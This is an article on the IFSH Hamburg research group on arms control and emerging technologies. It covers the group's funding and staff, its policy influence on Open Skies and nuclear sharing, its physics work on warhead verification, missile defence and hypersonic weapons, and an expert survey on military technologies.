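# The Research Group on Arms Control and Emerging Technologies at the IFSH in Hamburg

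## The group's task, money, staff and policy work

The Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg, or IFSH after its German name, has studied the conditions of peace and security since 1971. The city of Hamburg funds its basic budget, while ministries and foundations fund individual projects. According to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, more than 70 people worked there that year, including a serving officer of the German armed forces who teaches and publishes alongside the civilian researchers. Physicists, political scientists and historians work together in Arms Control and Emerging Technologies, one of the institute's three research areas. They study how new military technologies affect peace and which rules might limit them, and they advise the German government on both.

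Arms control means agreed limits or rules on weapons and their use, set by treaty or by looser commitments. Preventive arms control sets such limits before armed forces widely adopt a technology. The usual example of success is the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed in 1995, before armies had fielded them on any scale. The ban is part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). CCW members have also held discussions in Geneva on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a result. Any limit also raises the problem of verification, which means checking by inspection, sensors or data that states keep their commitments.

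### Origin and funding

Physicists at the IFSH worked on these questions well before the present unit was formed. Götz Neuneck, who came from a Max Planck Society working group on strategy and military technology, led the institute's earlier Interdisciplinary Research Group on Disarmament, Arms Control and Risk Technologies (IFAR²). His author page at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still lists him in that post. In January 2019 he became the first head of a much larger "research and transfer project" on arms control and new technologies. This core project remains the largest part of the research area. The group uses "transfer" to mean bringing research to ministries, parliament, media and the public. Ulrich Kühn, a historian and political scientist, took over the project on 1 October 2019 and now heads the whole research area.

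IFSH's *Review-Bericht Forschungs- und Transferprojekt Rüstungskontrolle und neue Technologien* (2021) is the fullest account of the project's early years. The project's own staff wrote it for a review that the Federal Foreign Office had initiated. According to the report, the ministry funded the project because demand for arms control expertise was rising while the supply shrank. The United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Russia had suspended its part in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and under Donald Trump the nuclear agreement with Iran and the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles came under threat. German arms control researchers were retiring, and limited funding and poor career prospects made it hard to attract successors. Expertise in the Bundestag, the German parliament, had also declined. The ministry's policy planning staff chose the IFSH for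 its long experience in the field, particularly in the natural sciences. Arms control weakened further in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty capping US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired.

The Foreign Office granted the project 3,976,138 euros for 2019 to 2022, about a million a year. Hamburg's science ministry added 450,000 euros and covered the rent for its offices in Hamburg and Berlin. The staff describe the project as the largest arms control research project ever funded in Germany and the largest research project in the institute's history.

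The Foreign Office then renewed the grant for four more years, until 2026, according to IFSH's flyer for the second phase, *Research and Transfer Project Arms Control and Emerging Technologies*. It is unclear whether the funding will continue after that. In November 2026 the core project's web page, IFSH's *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies*, still listed 13 participants but mentioned only the two funding phases since 2019. The institute as a whole has better funding prospects. In autumn 2025 the Hamburg parliament resolved that the city government should back an IFSH application to join the Leibniz Association, whose institutes receive joint federal and state funding, and the city is increasing its own contribution. That money would go to all of the institute's subjects, though, and the core project has depended on the ministry's grants.

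### Staff and projects

IFSH's staff page for the research area, *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies*, listed 23 people in November 2026, including five visiting or non-resident fellows. Twelve of the other 18 belong to the core project. Kühn works on nuclear policy and deterrence, including why Russia did not use nuclear weapons in Ukraine in autumn 2022. Franziska Stärk writes on nuclear weapons and justice between generations, Lukas Mengelkamp on conventional defence in Europe, and Tim Thies on missiles and the politics of military innovation. Sabine Mokry studies China's foreign policy and how autocracies cooperate on security. Anja Dahlmann, head of the Berlin office, follows the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, and Ondřej Rosendorf surveys public opinion on these weapons and on arms control. Tristan Volpe joined as a senior researcher after the 2025 annual report. The natural science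 module consists of Zahra Bagheri, who simulates the use of cosmic-ray particles to detect fissile material, and Timur Kadyshev, who calculates what missile defences can do. The other two team members are coordinators.

Three other projects sit beside the core project and have their own grants:

- **International Cybersecurity**, under Mateusz Łabuz, covers cyber operations, disinformation and deepfakes. The Foreign Office pays for it. When it began, the core project dropped its own cyber research, in December 2020, so that the ministry would not fund the same work twice.
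- **CBWNet**, a network on the norms against chemical and biological weapons, began in April 2022 with money from the federal research ministry. Alexander Kelle leads the IFSH's share; the partners are in Hamburg, Giessen and Frankfurt.
- **Challenges to Deep Cuts**, under Tobias Fella, runs a commission of German, Russian and American experts who draft proposals on nuclear arms control and on reducing the risk of military incidents. The Foreign Office extended it in March 2025 for two years.

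Judging by the funders listed in the annual report, nearly everyone on the staff page works on projects financed by one ministry, with Kelle the clear exception. Smaller grants from the German Foundation for Peace Research and the Carnegie Corporation of New York have paid for single studies.

The ministry picked the institute partly for its natural science, but the group's natural science staff is small and has shrunk since 2019. More than 150 people applied for the first eight research posts, and by the end of 2019 the team had ten researchers, four of them natural scientists. By May 2021 Moritz Kütt, a physicist who also has a degree in political science, was the only person on the core project's list with a natural science background. In November 2026 the natural science module had two of the ten researchers, not counting the coordinators and a visiting fellow.

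Recent departures explain some of this. Kütt left at the end of June 2025 and is now an associate professor of physics at the University of Hamburg. The laboratory he heads there, which does technical work on eliminating nuclear weapon programmes, opened on 1 July 2025, according to the university's *Hamburg Nuclear Disarmament Laboratory*. Christopher Fichtlscherer, who worked with him on methods for authenticating nuclear warheads, completed his doctorate in August 2025 and left at the end of September. Alexander Graef, a political scientist and the group's specialist on Russia and conventional forces, also left in June. He now leads the Russia–West programme at the European Leadership Network, a think tank, and the Deep Cuts Commission still lists him as a non-resident fellow of the IFSH. The research interests of Kütt's laboratory include particle measurements of the kind Bagheri simulates,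 so this expertise remains in Hamburg although Kütt has left the institute.

The subject matter has also shifted. The first grant covered nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, emerging technologies, conventional arms control, and the European security order. In 2025, with a war in Europe and few treaties left to study, the IFSH made nuclear and conventional deterrence the research area's main focus. Arms control remains the declared purpose, but a growing share of the output concerns how to deter an adversary when no agreement is expected soon.

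### Output and the 2021 review

The institute and the ministry had agreed on a results table, or "log frame", with numerical targets for the core project. The staff compared their output with it in 2021:

| Output | Target per year | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly publications | 6–8 | 30 | 37 |
| Policy briefs, reports and op-eds | 10–19 | 29 | 40 |
| Expert and background talks | 6–10 | 34 | 45 |
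| Media interviews and briefings | 20–30 | 70 | 73 |
| Small enquiries from ministries and parliament | 3–5 | 6 | 9 |
| Events, workshops and panels organised | 1–3 | 4 | 29 |
| Videos, podcasts and websites | 4–6 | 7 | 13 |
| Visiting fellowships | 3–4 | 5 | 2 |

The group exceeded its targets by large margins, but the targets were low. Six to eight scholarly publications a year is less than one for each of ten researchers, and the log frame set no target for peer-reviewed work. Of the 72 scholarly publications up to April 2021, 24 were peer-reviewed articles in indexed journals. That is a respectable number for a team that was complete only in late 2019, and a better measure of the research than the total. The project fell short where it depended on travel. Three to five researchers were to spend time inside the Foreign Office over the life of the grant, but because of the pandemic none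 had gone by April 2021.

The staff concluded that the project had exceeded its targets in almost every category and that a survey about it was positive throughout. They had an interest in a good result because renewal was at stake. An outside panel then assessed the project, and the IFSH flyer describes the panel as high-ranking and its verdict as favourable, without naming the members or giving their reasons. The ministry's later decision to fund four more years is a stronger sign of approval.

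### The Berlin office and two tests of influence

Much of the policy work is done through the institute's Berlin office, which opened in 2019 and was its first outside Hamburg. The office's first head, Pia Fuhrhop, had worked in the Bundestag for many years. The staff organise public events, brief members of parliament and their aides in private, and answer confidential questions from ministries. By April 2021 they had counted 51 direct exchanges with politicians and specialists, and 14 events. After the 2025 federal election the office offered new members of parliament short breakfast briefings on the nuclear order, conventional defence of the Baltic states and active cyber defence. In June 2025 researchers met defence ministry officials to discuss what NATO's revised regional defence plans mean for Germany.

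The best evidence for influence on the substance of policy is Graef's work on the Open Skies Treaty, since meetings alone do not show that anyone changed course. The treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, and each state had a quota of flights it could make and a quota it had to accept. From late 2019 there were signs that the United States would leave, and Germany and other European members had to decide whether the treaty was still worth keeping. Graef and Kütt broke down the flight quotas by country and built a website that displayed them. Graef used the data to argue that the treaty still built confidence between its members.

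According to the IFSH review, speakers at a British House of Lords hearing and a Bundestag motion by the opposition party Die Linke cited the work directly. The project team also briefed the Bundestag twice. Graef's proposals for handling the crisis then appeared "fast unverändert" (almost unchanged), in the staff's words, in a motion by the governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats and in a letter from a Bundestag subcommittee to members of the US Congress.

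The citation is documented, but the close resemblance between Graef's proposals and the coalition motion is the staff's own judgement. The resemblance is good circumstantial evidence of influence, especially after two briefings, though other advisers may have recommended the same steps. The governing coalition and an opposition party both drew on the work, which suggests that Graef supplied facts and wording for a position that already had broad support. The Bundestag could not control the outcome in any case. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia followed a year later.

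The second case concerned NATO's nuclear sharing arrangement, under which the United States stores nuclear bombs in Germany for German aircraft to deliver in a war. During a domestic debate on the arrangement in 2020, Fuhrhop, Kühn and their colleague Oliver Meier proposed, in the magazine *Der Spiegel* and elsewhere, withdrawing the bombs and linking this to a moratorium on nuclear build-up between NATO and Russia. Some Social Democrats and Greens in the Bundestag took up the idea of a moratorium. The critics included the Foreign Office, the group's funder, which the review mentions only in a parenthesis. Meanwhile, Kütt and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Greens, built a website on the technical, political and legal basis of nuclear sharing.

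The proposal had less influence than the Open Skies work. It entered the debate but did not change policy. Germany stayed in nuclear sharing and in 2022 chose the American F-35 as the next aircraft for the role. The episode is more informative about the group's independence, because three researchers on a ministry grant, including the project's head, publicly opposed a central element of government policy, and the ministry later renewed the grant. This evidence is limited, however, because by January 2023, when the second phase began, the Foreign Office had a new minister from the Greens, one of the parties in which the moratorium had found supporters.

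Dependence on the ministry's money could also subtly influence which questions the group studies. The project's leaders meet the ministry's planning staff regularly, and the two sides agreed on a yearly planning session with the whole team. *Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg*, the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's profile of the group, notes that Kühn once worked for the Foreign Office. Barbara Kunz, one of the project's early researchers, spent part of 2021 and 2022 on secondment to the ministry's policy planning unit. None of this shows that officials steered a finding, but it does mean that funder and researchers share the premise that arms control is worth having and that Germany should do more for it. The staff are open about this. According to the review, most of them tie their proposals to ideas of "cooperative security".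 A reader who doubts that premise has more reason to scrutinise the policy recommendations than the flight counts.

Funding from other sources gives the researchers some freedom to work on the same sensitive subject. With a grant from the Carnegie Corporation, Stärk is studying how foreign minister Guido Westerwelle tried and failed in 2009 and 2010 to have the American bombs withdrawn from Germany. The study draws on dozens of interviews and the archives of the foreign and defence ministries.

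## Physics: nuclear verification, missile defence and hypersonic weapons

Past nuclear treaties mostly limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which inspectors and satellites can count. A treaty on warheads, such as an agreement to scrap the bombs stored in Germany, would be harder to check because a warhead is small and its design is secret. The IFSH physicists have spent much of their time on that problem. They have also calculated what missiles and missile defences can do. Outsiders can test official claims on this subject with public data and a computer.

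### Warhead authentication

Warhead authentication means measuring an object to confirm that it is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. If a state promises to dismantle 100 warheads but ten of the 100 sealed containers it delivers hold fakes, it keeps ten weapons. The inspector therefore needs proof that each container holds a real warhead, but the owner will not let a foreigner learn the warhead's shape, mass or composition. Durham (2018), in *Cosmic Ray Muon Radiography Applications in Safeguards and Arms Control*, calls this an inherent conflict because the answer must be unequivocal while the design stays hidden.

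The least intrusive way is to record the radiation that the object already emits. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector that sorts them by energy produces a spectrum with recognisable peaks. Plutonium also emits neutrons in small bursts, and the number that arrive close together is a clue to its mass. A detailed spectrum would reveal too much, so engineers put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. The barrier compares the measurement with a template recorded from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and shows only a pass or a fail.

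Both sides then have to trust the box. The warhead's owner fears that it stores secrets, and the inspector fears a hidden switch that makes every result a pass. Kütt worked on this problem at Princeton before he came to Hamburg. He and Alexander Glaser built the Information Barrier eXperimental II (IBX II) using a processor from the 1970s. The chip is simple enough for both sides to examine, and its makers could hardly have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. However, even trusted electronics cannot distinguish a warhead from a fake that emits the same radiation.

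Kütt and Fichtlscherer took up that question in a project that ran from March 2021 to February 2025, according to IFSH's *Nuclear Warhead Authentication Based on Gamma and Neutron Emissions*. The institute's project announcement confirms the start date. The 2025 annual report lists it as running "since 02/2025", evidently because someone entered the end date as the start date.

The main result comes from simulations in *Uniqueness, Reproducibility and Discrimination of Nuclear Warhead Gamma Signatures* (Fichtlscherer and Kütt, 2024). They used theoretical warhead models because the real designs are secret. The models include a bare plutonium core and versions of two American warheads, the W78 and W87, each with and without its re-entry vehicle, according to the code and data that Fichtlscherer published with the study in *Hoax or Real*. A Monte Carlo program followed gamma rays one at a time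 through the layers of each model. At every step, random numbers weighted by known probabilities determined how far the ray travelled and whether the material scattered or absorbed it. The program simulated a very large number of rays, and those that escaped made up the spectrum outside the object.

The two physicists next simulated a common sodium-iodide detector, whose blurring of the peaks they fitted to real measurements. Finally they reduced each spectrum to the few numbers that an information barrier compares. IBX II sorts all gamma rays into 12 broad energy bins, and a system from Sandia National Laboratories, the Trusted Radiation Identification System, uses 14. Broad bins hide the design, but they also make life easier for a cheater, as a little algebra shows. Let *t*ₖ be the warhead's count in bin *k*, and *s*ⱼₖ the count that one unit of isotope *j* produces there. The cheater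 needs amounts *a*ⱼ, none of them negative, such that

*a*₁*s*₁ₖ + *a*₂*s*₂ₖ + … ≈ *t*ₖ for each of the 12 bins.

A mixture has to meet only 12 conditions, and there are many isotopes to choose from. If any mixture meets them exactly, one with at most 12 isotopes does too. Every real test must also allow some tolerance, which makes the conditions easier to meet.

Fichtlscherer and Kütt looked for fakes that a cheater could pass off as real warheads. They tried warheads with reactor-grade instead of weapon-grade plutonium, mixtures of gamma-emitting isotopes, and isotopes combined with neutron sources. They found that many signatures are not unique and that a fake might imitate them. Systems with few bins also performed poorly on real warheads of different ages. Some of the plutonium decays into americium, which also emits gamma rays, so an old warhead's signature can differ from that of a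 new one of the same type. If inspectors widen the tolerance to accept both, fakes can pass more easily.

Nobody has built such a fake, and the warhead models are informed guesses, which limits what the study can show about any particular weapon. This weakens its warning less, because whoever wants to rely on the test has to show that it works. The practical difficulty of cheating is a stronger objection. A cheater would need enough of the right isotopes, would have to handle them safely, and would have to get the finished object past every other check. The published data include a list of isotopes available from a US government supplier, which helps in judging how hard this would be, though a state with its own reactors could make some of them itself.

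One way to discourage cheating is to choose better bins for the gamma spectrum. In *Improving Warhead Authentication using Gamma Spectroscopy*, Fichtlscherer and Kütt looked for ways of dividing the spectrum that would resist fakes and also reveal less about the weapon. Another way is to add a second kind of measurement, so that a fake has to match both. Neutrons are the obvious candidate. However, in *Simulating the Passive Neutron and Gamma Signatures of Containerized Nuclear Warheads*, Sonder, Prünte and colleagues (2023) found that counting neutron bursts cannot be expected to give correct results for intact warheads, because the surrounding materials interact too strongly with the neutrons. Olaf Schumann and colleagues at the Fraunhofer institute INT were more positive after real measurements in Mol, Belgium, in 2023. In an abstract in the German Physical Society's conference programme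 *Working Group on Physics and Disarmament* (2025), they call neutron counting valuable for matching an object to a template, provided that inspectors combine it with a method such as gamma spectrometry. The two results are compatible, because identical objects should distort the neutron signal in the same way even if the distortion makes it a poor guide to the mass of plutonium.

An inspector can also irradiate a warhead instead of only measuring the radiation it emits on its own. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes a laboratory experiment that used an accelerator to excite atomic nuclei, which then emit gamma rays specific to each isotope. This method is harder to fool than passive detection, but it requires an accelerator at the inspection site.

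The Hamburg work on fake warheads continues at Kütt's university laboratory. In DPG's *Working Group on Physics and Disarmament* (2026), Emma Lucke, Fichtlscherer and Kütt report that shielded mixtures of isotopes can produce signatures indistinguishable from those of the model warheads. They had not yet determined whether shielding gives a cheater any advantage over unshielded material.

### Muons for Peace

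A cheater can use shielding to block both gamma rays and neutrons. This matters most when inspectors want to confirm a state's claim that it has no weapons at a site. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) describes a practice inspection of this kind at a Swiss military facility on 8 March 2023. Zahra Bagheri works with Foreign Office funding on the "Muons for Peace" project, which looks for a signal that shielding cannot suppress.

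Muons resemble electrons but are about 200 times heavier. Cosmic rays create them high in the atmosphere, and they can pass through metres of rock or concrete. Dense heavy metals such as uranium and plutonium deflect muons because their nuclei are strongly charged. Physicists can measure this deflection with one detector in front of the object and another behind it. The metals also slow muons and stop the slowest ones, so a single detector on the far side counts fewer muons from that direction. In *Muons for Peace*, Datz, Horns and Kütt (2023) chose this second method because it needs only one detector and suits structures 10 to 100 metres across, such as storage bunkers.

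Their abstract mentions simulated measuring times without giving any, so the following estimate is an illustration, not the group's result. Durham puts the muon rate at sea level at about 10,000 per square metre per minute. A detector measuring 1.2 by 1.2 metres, the size he and his colleagues used in an experiment on nuclear fuel, would register about 14,400 muons a minute from all directions. Suppose the bunker contains 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount that international inspectors treat as enough for one bomb, in a solid ball about 9 centimetres across. A muon passing through the ball travels 6 centimetres on average and loses about 0.12 GeV, or 3 per cent of the average muon's 4 GeV. The estimate therefore assumes that the ball stops 3 per cent of the muons that hit it.

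Random counts fluctuate by roughly the square root of their number. If 10,000 muons are expected, the count varies by about 100 either way by chance, and the ball removes 300. A shadow three times the noise is a reasonable minimum, so the measurement needs 10,000 muons heading through the ball towards the detector. About 66 muons a minute cross an object of this size, but few of them continue to the detector. A detector 5 metres directly below the ball catches about 2.4 a minute and needs three days. Fewer muons arrive at a slant. At 60 degrees from the vertical, the rate falls to a quarter and the measurement takes 11 or 12 days. At the same angle and twice the distance, it takes about six and a half weeks.

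Waiting that long is feasible at a disused bunker, but the walls are a worse problem. Half a metre of concrete, or 15 centimetres of steel, slows muons about as much as the plutonium ball does, so the inspectors must know the building well or look at it from several sides. A shadow could come from plutonium or from a lathe, and would call for a closer look. The method is better suited to proving absence, because if there are no unexplained shadows, there is no large lump of heavy metal, whatever shielding surrounds it.

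Experiments on related tasks suggest that the method is physically sound but slow. At Idaho National Laboratory, Durham's team placed detectors on both sides of a steel cask for spent nuclear fuel and recorded deflected muons for about nine weeks. They could locate two or more missing fuel assemblies with high confidence, but could detect a single missing assembly with only 98 per cent confidence. They also discarded part of the data because wind had shaken the detectors. A fuel cask holds far more heavy metal than a warhead, and the team could put a detector on each side of it.

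A different muon method might help with authentication. Some muons stop inside uranium or plutonium, and the nuclei that capture them emit neutrons. Physicists at Los Alamos used this effect to distinguish three 20-kilogram uranium cubes under a steel plate after 24 hours. *Detecting Special Nuclear Material Using Muon-Induced Neutron Emission* (2014) suggests limiting the exposure so that the image shows whether fissile material is present but is too coarse to reveal the design. Kütt and Alexandra Datz included the idea in their first outline of the Hamburg project, in DPG's *Fissile Materials and Detection* (2022).

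At the same conference, Lennart Wilde and Kütt presented an alternative to the muon telescope. They simulated a nuclear weapon inside a common type of German aircraft shelter and found that its neutrons escape mostly through the steel door. A detector placed there would have the best chance of picking them up, partly because the concrete blocks some of the natural background radiation. This is probably the cheaper check if the owner has not added shielding. If inspectors suspect added shielding, muon detection would be worth the longer wait. The Hamburg project has so far produced conference talks and simulations, and IFSH's page on Zahra Bagheri lists no paper from it yet.

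### Watching missiles without a treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres until it ended in 2019. Kütt's team then looked for a way to monitor the Russian missiles without a treaty or Russia's cooperation. In the 2021 review, IFSH staff described a "geographical" approach based on satellite remote sensing. The Foreign Office had already asked for the results, and the team planned to publish them in a peer-reviewed science journal by the end of that year.

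In 2023 Kütt, Kühn and the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a policy journal, about using remote monitoring to verify geographical limits on missiles. Checking that a region is free of mobile launchers is easier than counting all of those in Russia, because an analyst needs to watch only the region's bases and roads. One clear sighting is enough to disprove a claim that the region has none.

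Clouds, garages and camouflage can still hide launchers from satellites, and images of a launcher do not show the range of the missile inside. Satellite monitoring can therefore detect a large deployment with bases and regular exercises more easily than a few hidden launchers. The method is still useful because a large deployment would matter more to the military balance.

### What Arrow 3 can protect

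In 2023 Germany ordered the Israeli Arrow 3 system to defend against such missiles. The price was 3.6 billion euros according to Siebold (2025) of Reuters and about 4 billion according to the IFSH. The first site went into service in December 2025. Two more are planned in Bavaria and Schleswig-Holstein, and DW reports that full protection is expected by 2030.

Kadyshev and Kütt (2024), in *Analyzing the Utility of Arrow 3 for European Missile Defense*, assessed how useful the purchase is. They derived the interceptor's performance from public information and calculated its footprint, the area on the ground that one site can protect against a given missile. They also released the software, MD FCC, so others can repeat the calculation with different assumptions.

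The footprint of an interceptor battery, the area it can protect, depends mainly on time. The radar has to detect the incoming missile, the crew has to launch, and the interceptor has to reach the missile's path before the missile drops below the lowest altitude at which the interceptor works. In an example with round numbers, not Arrow 3's own, an interceptor averages 2 kilometres per second, works above 100 kilometres, and launches 20 seconds after detection. If the missile takes 200 seconds from detection to reach the 100-kilometre line, the interceptor can fly 360 kilometres in the remaining 180 seconds and reach targets up to about 350 kilometres away horizontally. That circle is slightly larger than Germany. A missile twice as fast leaves only 80 seconds of flight, and the circle shrinks to about an eighth of that area, roughly the size of Lower Saxony. A map of the area a battery protects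 is therefore of little use unless it specifies the type of missile.

The altitude limit matters just as much, because Arrow 3 intercepts missiles above the atmosphere and many of Russia's never fly that high. Cruise missiles fly low, and the short-range Iskander, which Russia has stationed in Kaliningrad about 500 kilometres from Berlin, stays too low for Arrow 3 throughout its flight. Siebold reports that Germany assigns defence against the Iskander to its Patriot batteries and wants Arrow for intermediate-range missiles, which it regards as the main threat to its population and infrastructure.

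The case for Arrow 3 therefore rests largely on missiles like the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range weapon that Russia first fired at Ukraine in November 2024. Militarnyi's *Germany’s Arrow-3*, citing the newspaper Die Welt, reports that the German system cannot yet intercept it. The best argument for buying the system anyway, given by Wachs (2023) in *Russian Missiles and the European Sky Shield Initiative*, is a political benefit that a footprint cannot measure. She thought a Russian missile attack on NATO unlikely in the short term, but expected better defences to weaken Russia's power to coerce the alliance in the longer run.

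Calculations from public data can overestimate or underestimate a system's performance, since manufacturers exaggerate and armed forces conceal. The open software is a reasonable response, because critics with better numbers can enter them. A footprint also makes the defence look better than it is, because it shows where an interceptor can arrive in time but not whether it will hit.

### The price of a larger shield

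Kadyshev and the physicist Igor Moric compared what the United States would have to pay for a defence against a major nuclear strike with what an attacker would pay to overwhelm it. Their paper, *Forecasting Costs of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense Against a Major Nuclear Strike*, was published in 2024 in the journal Defence and Peace Economics. They found that the defender would have to spend far more than the attacker, and that the gap widens quickly as the interceptors become less reliable.

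A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows why. Suppose 100 warheads are on their way and the defender wants a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all. Each warhead's chance of getting through must then be no more than about one in a thousand. If a single interceptor hits nine times out of ten, three per warhead are enough, or 300 in total. If it hits only half the time, the defender needs ten per warhead, or 1,000. Every decoy that the sensors mistake for a warhead adds another three or ten interceptors to the total, and decoys cost the attacker very little.

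This assumes that interceptors fail independently of one another. A shared fault, such as a radar that misidentifies the target, would make all ten shots fail, so the real figure could be worse. Supporters of missile defence reply that even a partial defence makes an attacker less certain of success. That argument is reasonable for a small arsenal like North Korea's but weaker for Russia's, because Russia can restore its confidence by adding warheads, which costs less than adding interceptors. Kadyshev has continued to work on the subject, and in 2025 he brought international experts to Berlin to discuss the economics and security effects of new spending on missile defence.

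### Hypersonic weapons

Proponents often present hypersonic weapons as a way to get past any such missile shield. A rocket accelerates a boost-glide vehicle to high speed, and the vehicle then glides and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere without an engine. The most useful technical assessment in the group's network comes from a non-member, David Wright of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who spoke in 2026 at the German Physical Society (DPG) working group that Neuneck helps to run. Drawing on flight physics and computer simulation, Wright concludes in his abstract in the DPG programme that many claims about these weapons are "overstated or incorrect" when the weapons are compared with existing ballistic missiles.

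The claim about speed is the weakest. "Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound, and long-range ballistic missiles have exceeded that since the 1950s. They also spend most of their flight in space, where there is no air resistance to slow them. A glider needs air for lift, and the same air creates drag throughout the glide. Analysts put the ratio of lift to drag at about 2.6 for the HTV-2, an American test glider. With that ratio, a vehicle that starts its glide at 6 kilometres per second can cover some 7,000 kilometres, but it steadily loses speed and arrives slower than a ballistic warhead would. The claim does hold in comparison with ordinary cruise missiles, which are much slower than gliders.

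The claim that hypersonic gliders shorten warning time is partly right. Because the Earth is curved, a radar on the ground sees a glider at 40 kilometres altitude only from about 700 kilometres away. At 3 kilometres per second, the glider arrives about four minutes later. The same radar can see a ballistic warhead 500 kilometres up from about 2,600 kilometres away. But infrared satellites detect the hot rocket at launch in both cases. A state with good satellites therefore loses little warning that an attack has begun, while one that depends on ground radar loses a lot.

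The claim that a glider's target is ambiguous holds up best. A ballistic missile's path reveals its approximate target soon after the engine stops, whereas a glider can turn, and the defender may not know until late whether it is heading for an airfield or a nuclear command post. However, a glider with a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6 loses at least 18 per cent of its speed when it changes course by 30 degrees, and so a good deal of its remaining range. The set of possible targets is therefore wide at first and narrows as the glider slows. The glider flies too low for Arrow 3 to intercept, but near its target it is slow enough that short-range defences have a chance of stopping it.

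These figures depend on estimates, since no government publishes the lift-to-drag ratio of its weapons. A glider with a higher ratio would fly farther and lose less speed when turning. Drag would still slow it, so the comparison with ballistic missiles would change only in degree.

The location of missiles may affect the risk of escalation more than whether they are glide vehicles. In the DPG programme for 2025, Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at TU Dortmund, discusses the American plan of 2024 to station conventional missiles in Germany, some of them hypersonic, with ranges of 500 to 3,000 kilometres. He argues that land-based missiles with short flight times could increase Russian fears of a surprise attack and give both sides reason to arm faster. He also disputes that NATO has a "deterrence gap" to fill. Supporters of the deployment answer that Russia already has many such missiles aimed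 at Western Europe, which Altmann accepts. The two sides disagree about how Russia would react in a crisis, which flight calculations cannot determine.

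## Surveys: expert forecasts and public opinion on autonomous weapons

The research area has used surveys to study questions that calculation cannot settle. Its researchers have asked specialists how new technologies will affect the risk of war, and they have asked ordinary people in several countries whether they would accept autonomous weapons.

### The 2022 expert forecast

For *Negative Multiplicity* (2022), Favaro, Renic and Kühn asked 30 specialists from Western Europe and North America to judge the military uses of twelve technologies up to 2040. The experts filled in a long questionnaire once, in autumn 2021, and discussed the first results in small groups that November. The list contained four uses of AI (command and reconnaissance, weapons, cyber operations, and information warfare) and two of quantum technology. The other six were anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy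 weapons such as lasers, physical enhancement of soldiers, cognitive enhancement of soldiers, and synthetic biology.

The experts rated the maturity of each technology in the United States, Russia and China for 2021, 2030 and 2040, on a scale from 1 (scientists have observed the basic principles) to 9 (a working system has been proven in operation). They then answered 39 questions about the technologies' effects, on a scale from 0 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very high extent"). Some questions dealt with strategic stability, that is, whether a technology would give states reason to build up their nuclear forces or to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. The rest dealt with humanitarian principles, above all the rules that protect civilians in war.

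The experts expected all twelve technologies to do harm in at least one of these areas. They rated six as harmful in all of them: anti-satellite, hypersonic and directed-energy weapons, and AI for weapons, cyber operations and information warfare. Anti-satellite weapons had the worst overall balance. An attack on early-warning satellites could look like the start of a nuclear strike, and much of civilian life depends on satellites. Synthetic biology scored by far the worst on humanitarian principles, because nobody can aim a contagious pathogen at soldiers alone. AI for command and reconnaissance had the most balanced scores. The experts thought it could give leaders a clearer picture in a crisis, but feared that officers would accept its advice uncritically. They expected half of the technologies to be deployable by 2030 and all of them by 2040, in all three countries.

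Each score is based on ratings from only some of the 30 experts, because each expert had to rate only five technologies. The study collected about 8,000 numbers, 48 for every technology that an expert rated in full, which implies roughly 14 experts per technology, or somewhat more if many skipped questions. The questions also asked what a technology *could* do, not how likely it is to do it.

The experts' agreement about 2040 is less meaningful than it appears. For almost every technology, they disagreed more about its maturity in 2021 than in 2040, although the present should be easier to judge. This is probably because the scale stops at 9, so a technology that keeps maturing has to end up near the top. Favaro and her colleagues add that naming 2040 as the end date may have suggested the answer.

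They also ran a clustering algorithm, which sorted the technologies into five groups by how similar their scores were. From this they conclude that technically different technologies can have similar effects, so arms control should consider several at once. Their main evidence is the most harmful group, which combines anti-satellite, hypersonic and directed-energy weapons with AI for information warfare. But they had put the first three in one category before the survey began. Each of the other four groups contains only one kind of technology: AI, quantum technology, human enhancement or synthetic biology. The algorithm nearly reproduced the original categories, and the conclusion depends largely on where it placed AI for information warfare. Twelve technologies are also too few for such a method to be very reliable, and the standard measure of how cleanly the groups separate was below 0.5,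 which statisticians usually consider weak. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a precedent they cite, supports their policy advice better, because its negotiators linked limits on defensive missiles to limits on offensive ones.

### AI and drones by 2026

Part of the forecast can now be compared with recent wars. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes autonomous drones and ground robots as an important feature of Ukraine's defence against Russia. It also cites reports that American forces used AI to select targets for air strikes on Iran in 2026. This reportedly allowed them to hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time, and civilian casualties were also reported.

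The experts of 2021 foresaw the main attractions and dangers of AI weapons. They named speed as a reason for armed forces to want them, and warned of flawed targeting data and a loss of human control. They were less accurate in predicting which technologies would matter soonest. Among the high-impact technologies, they considered anti-satellite weapons and AI for cyber operations and information warfare the most deployable in 2021, and expected directed-energy and hypersonic weapons to join them by 2030. Neither list included AI for weapons, and several experts doubted that it would deliver what its advocates promised.

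The survey was poorly suited to anticipating the role of drones in Ukraine. It had no separate category for drones, which came up as swarms under AI weapons and as targets under directed-energy weapons. Its maturity ratings covered only the United States, Russia and China, which excluded any smaller state developing autonomous drones during a war. Its stability questions concerned nuclear weapons, whereas the drones in Ukraine have mattered mostly in conventional fighting.

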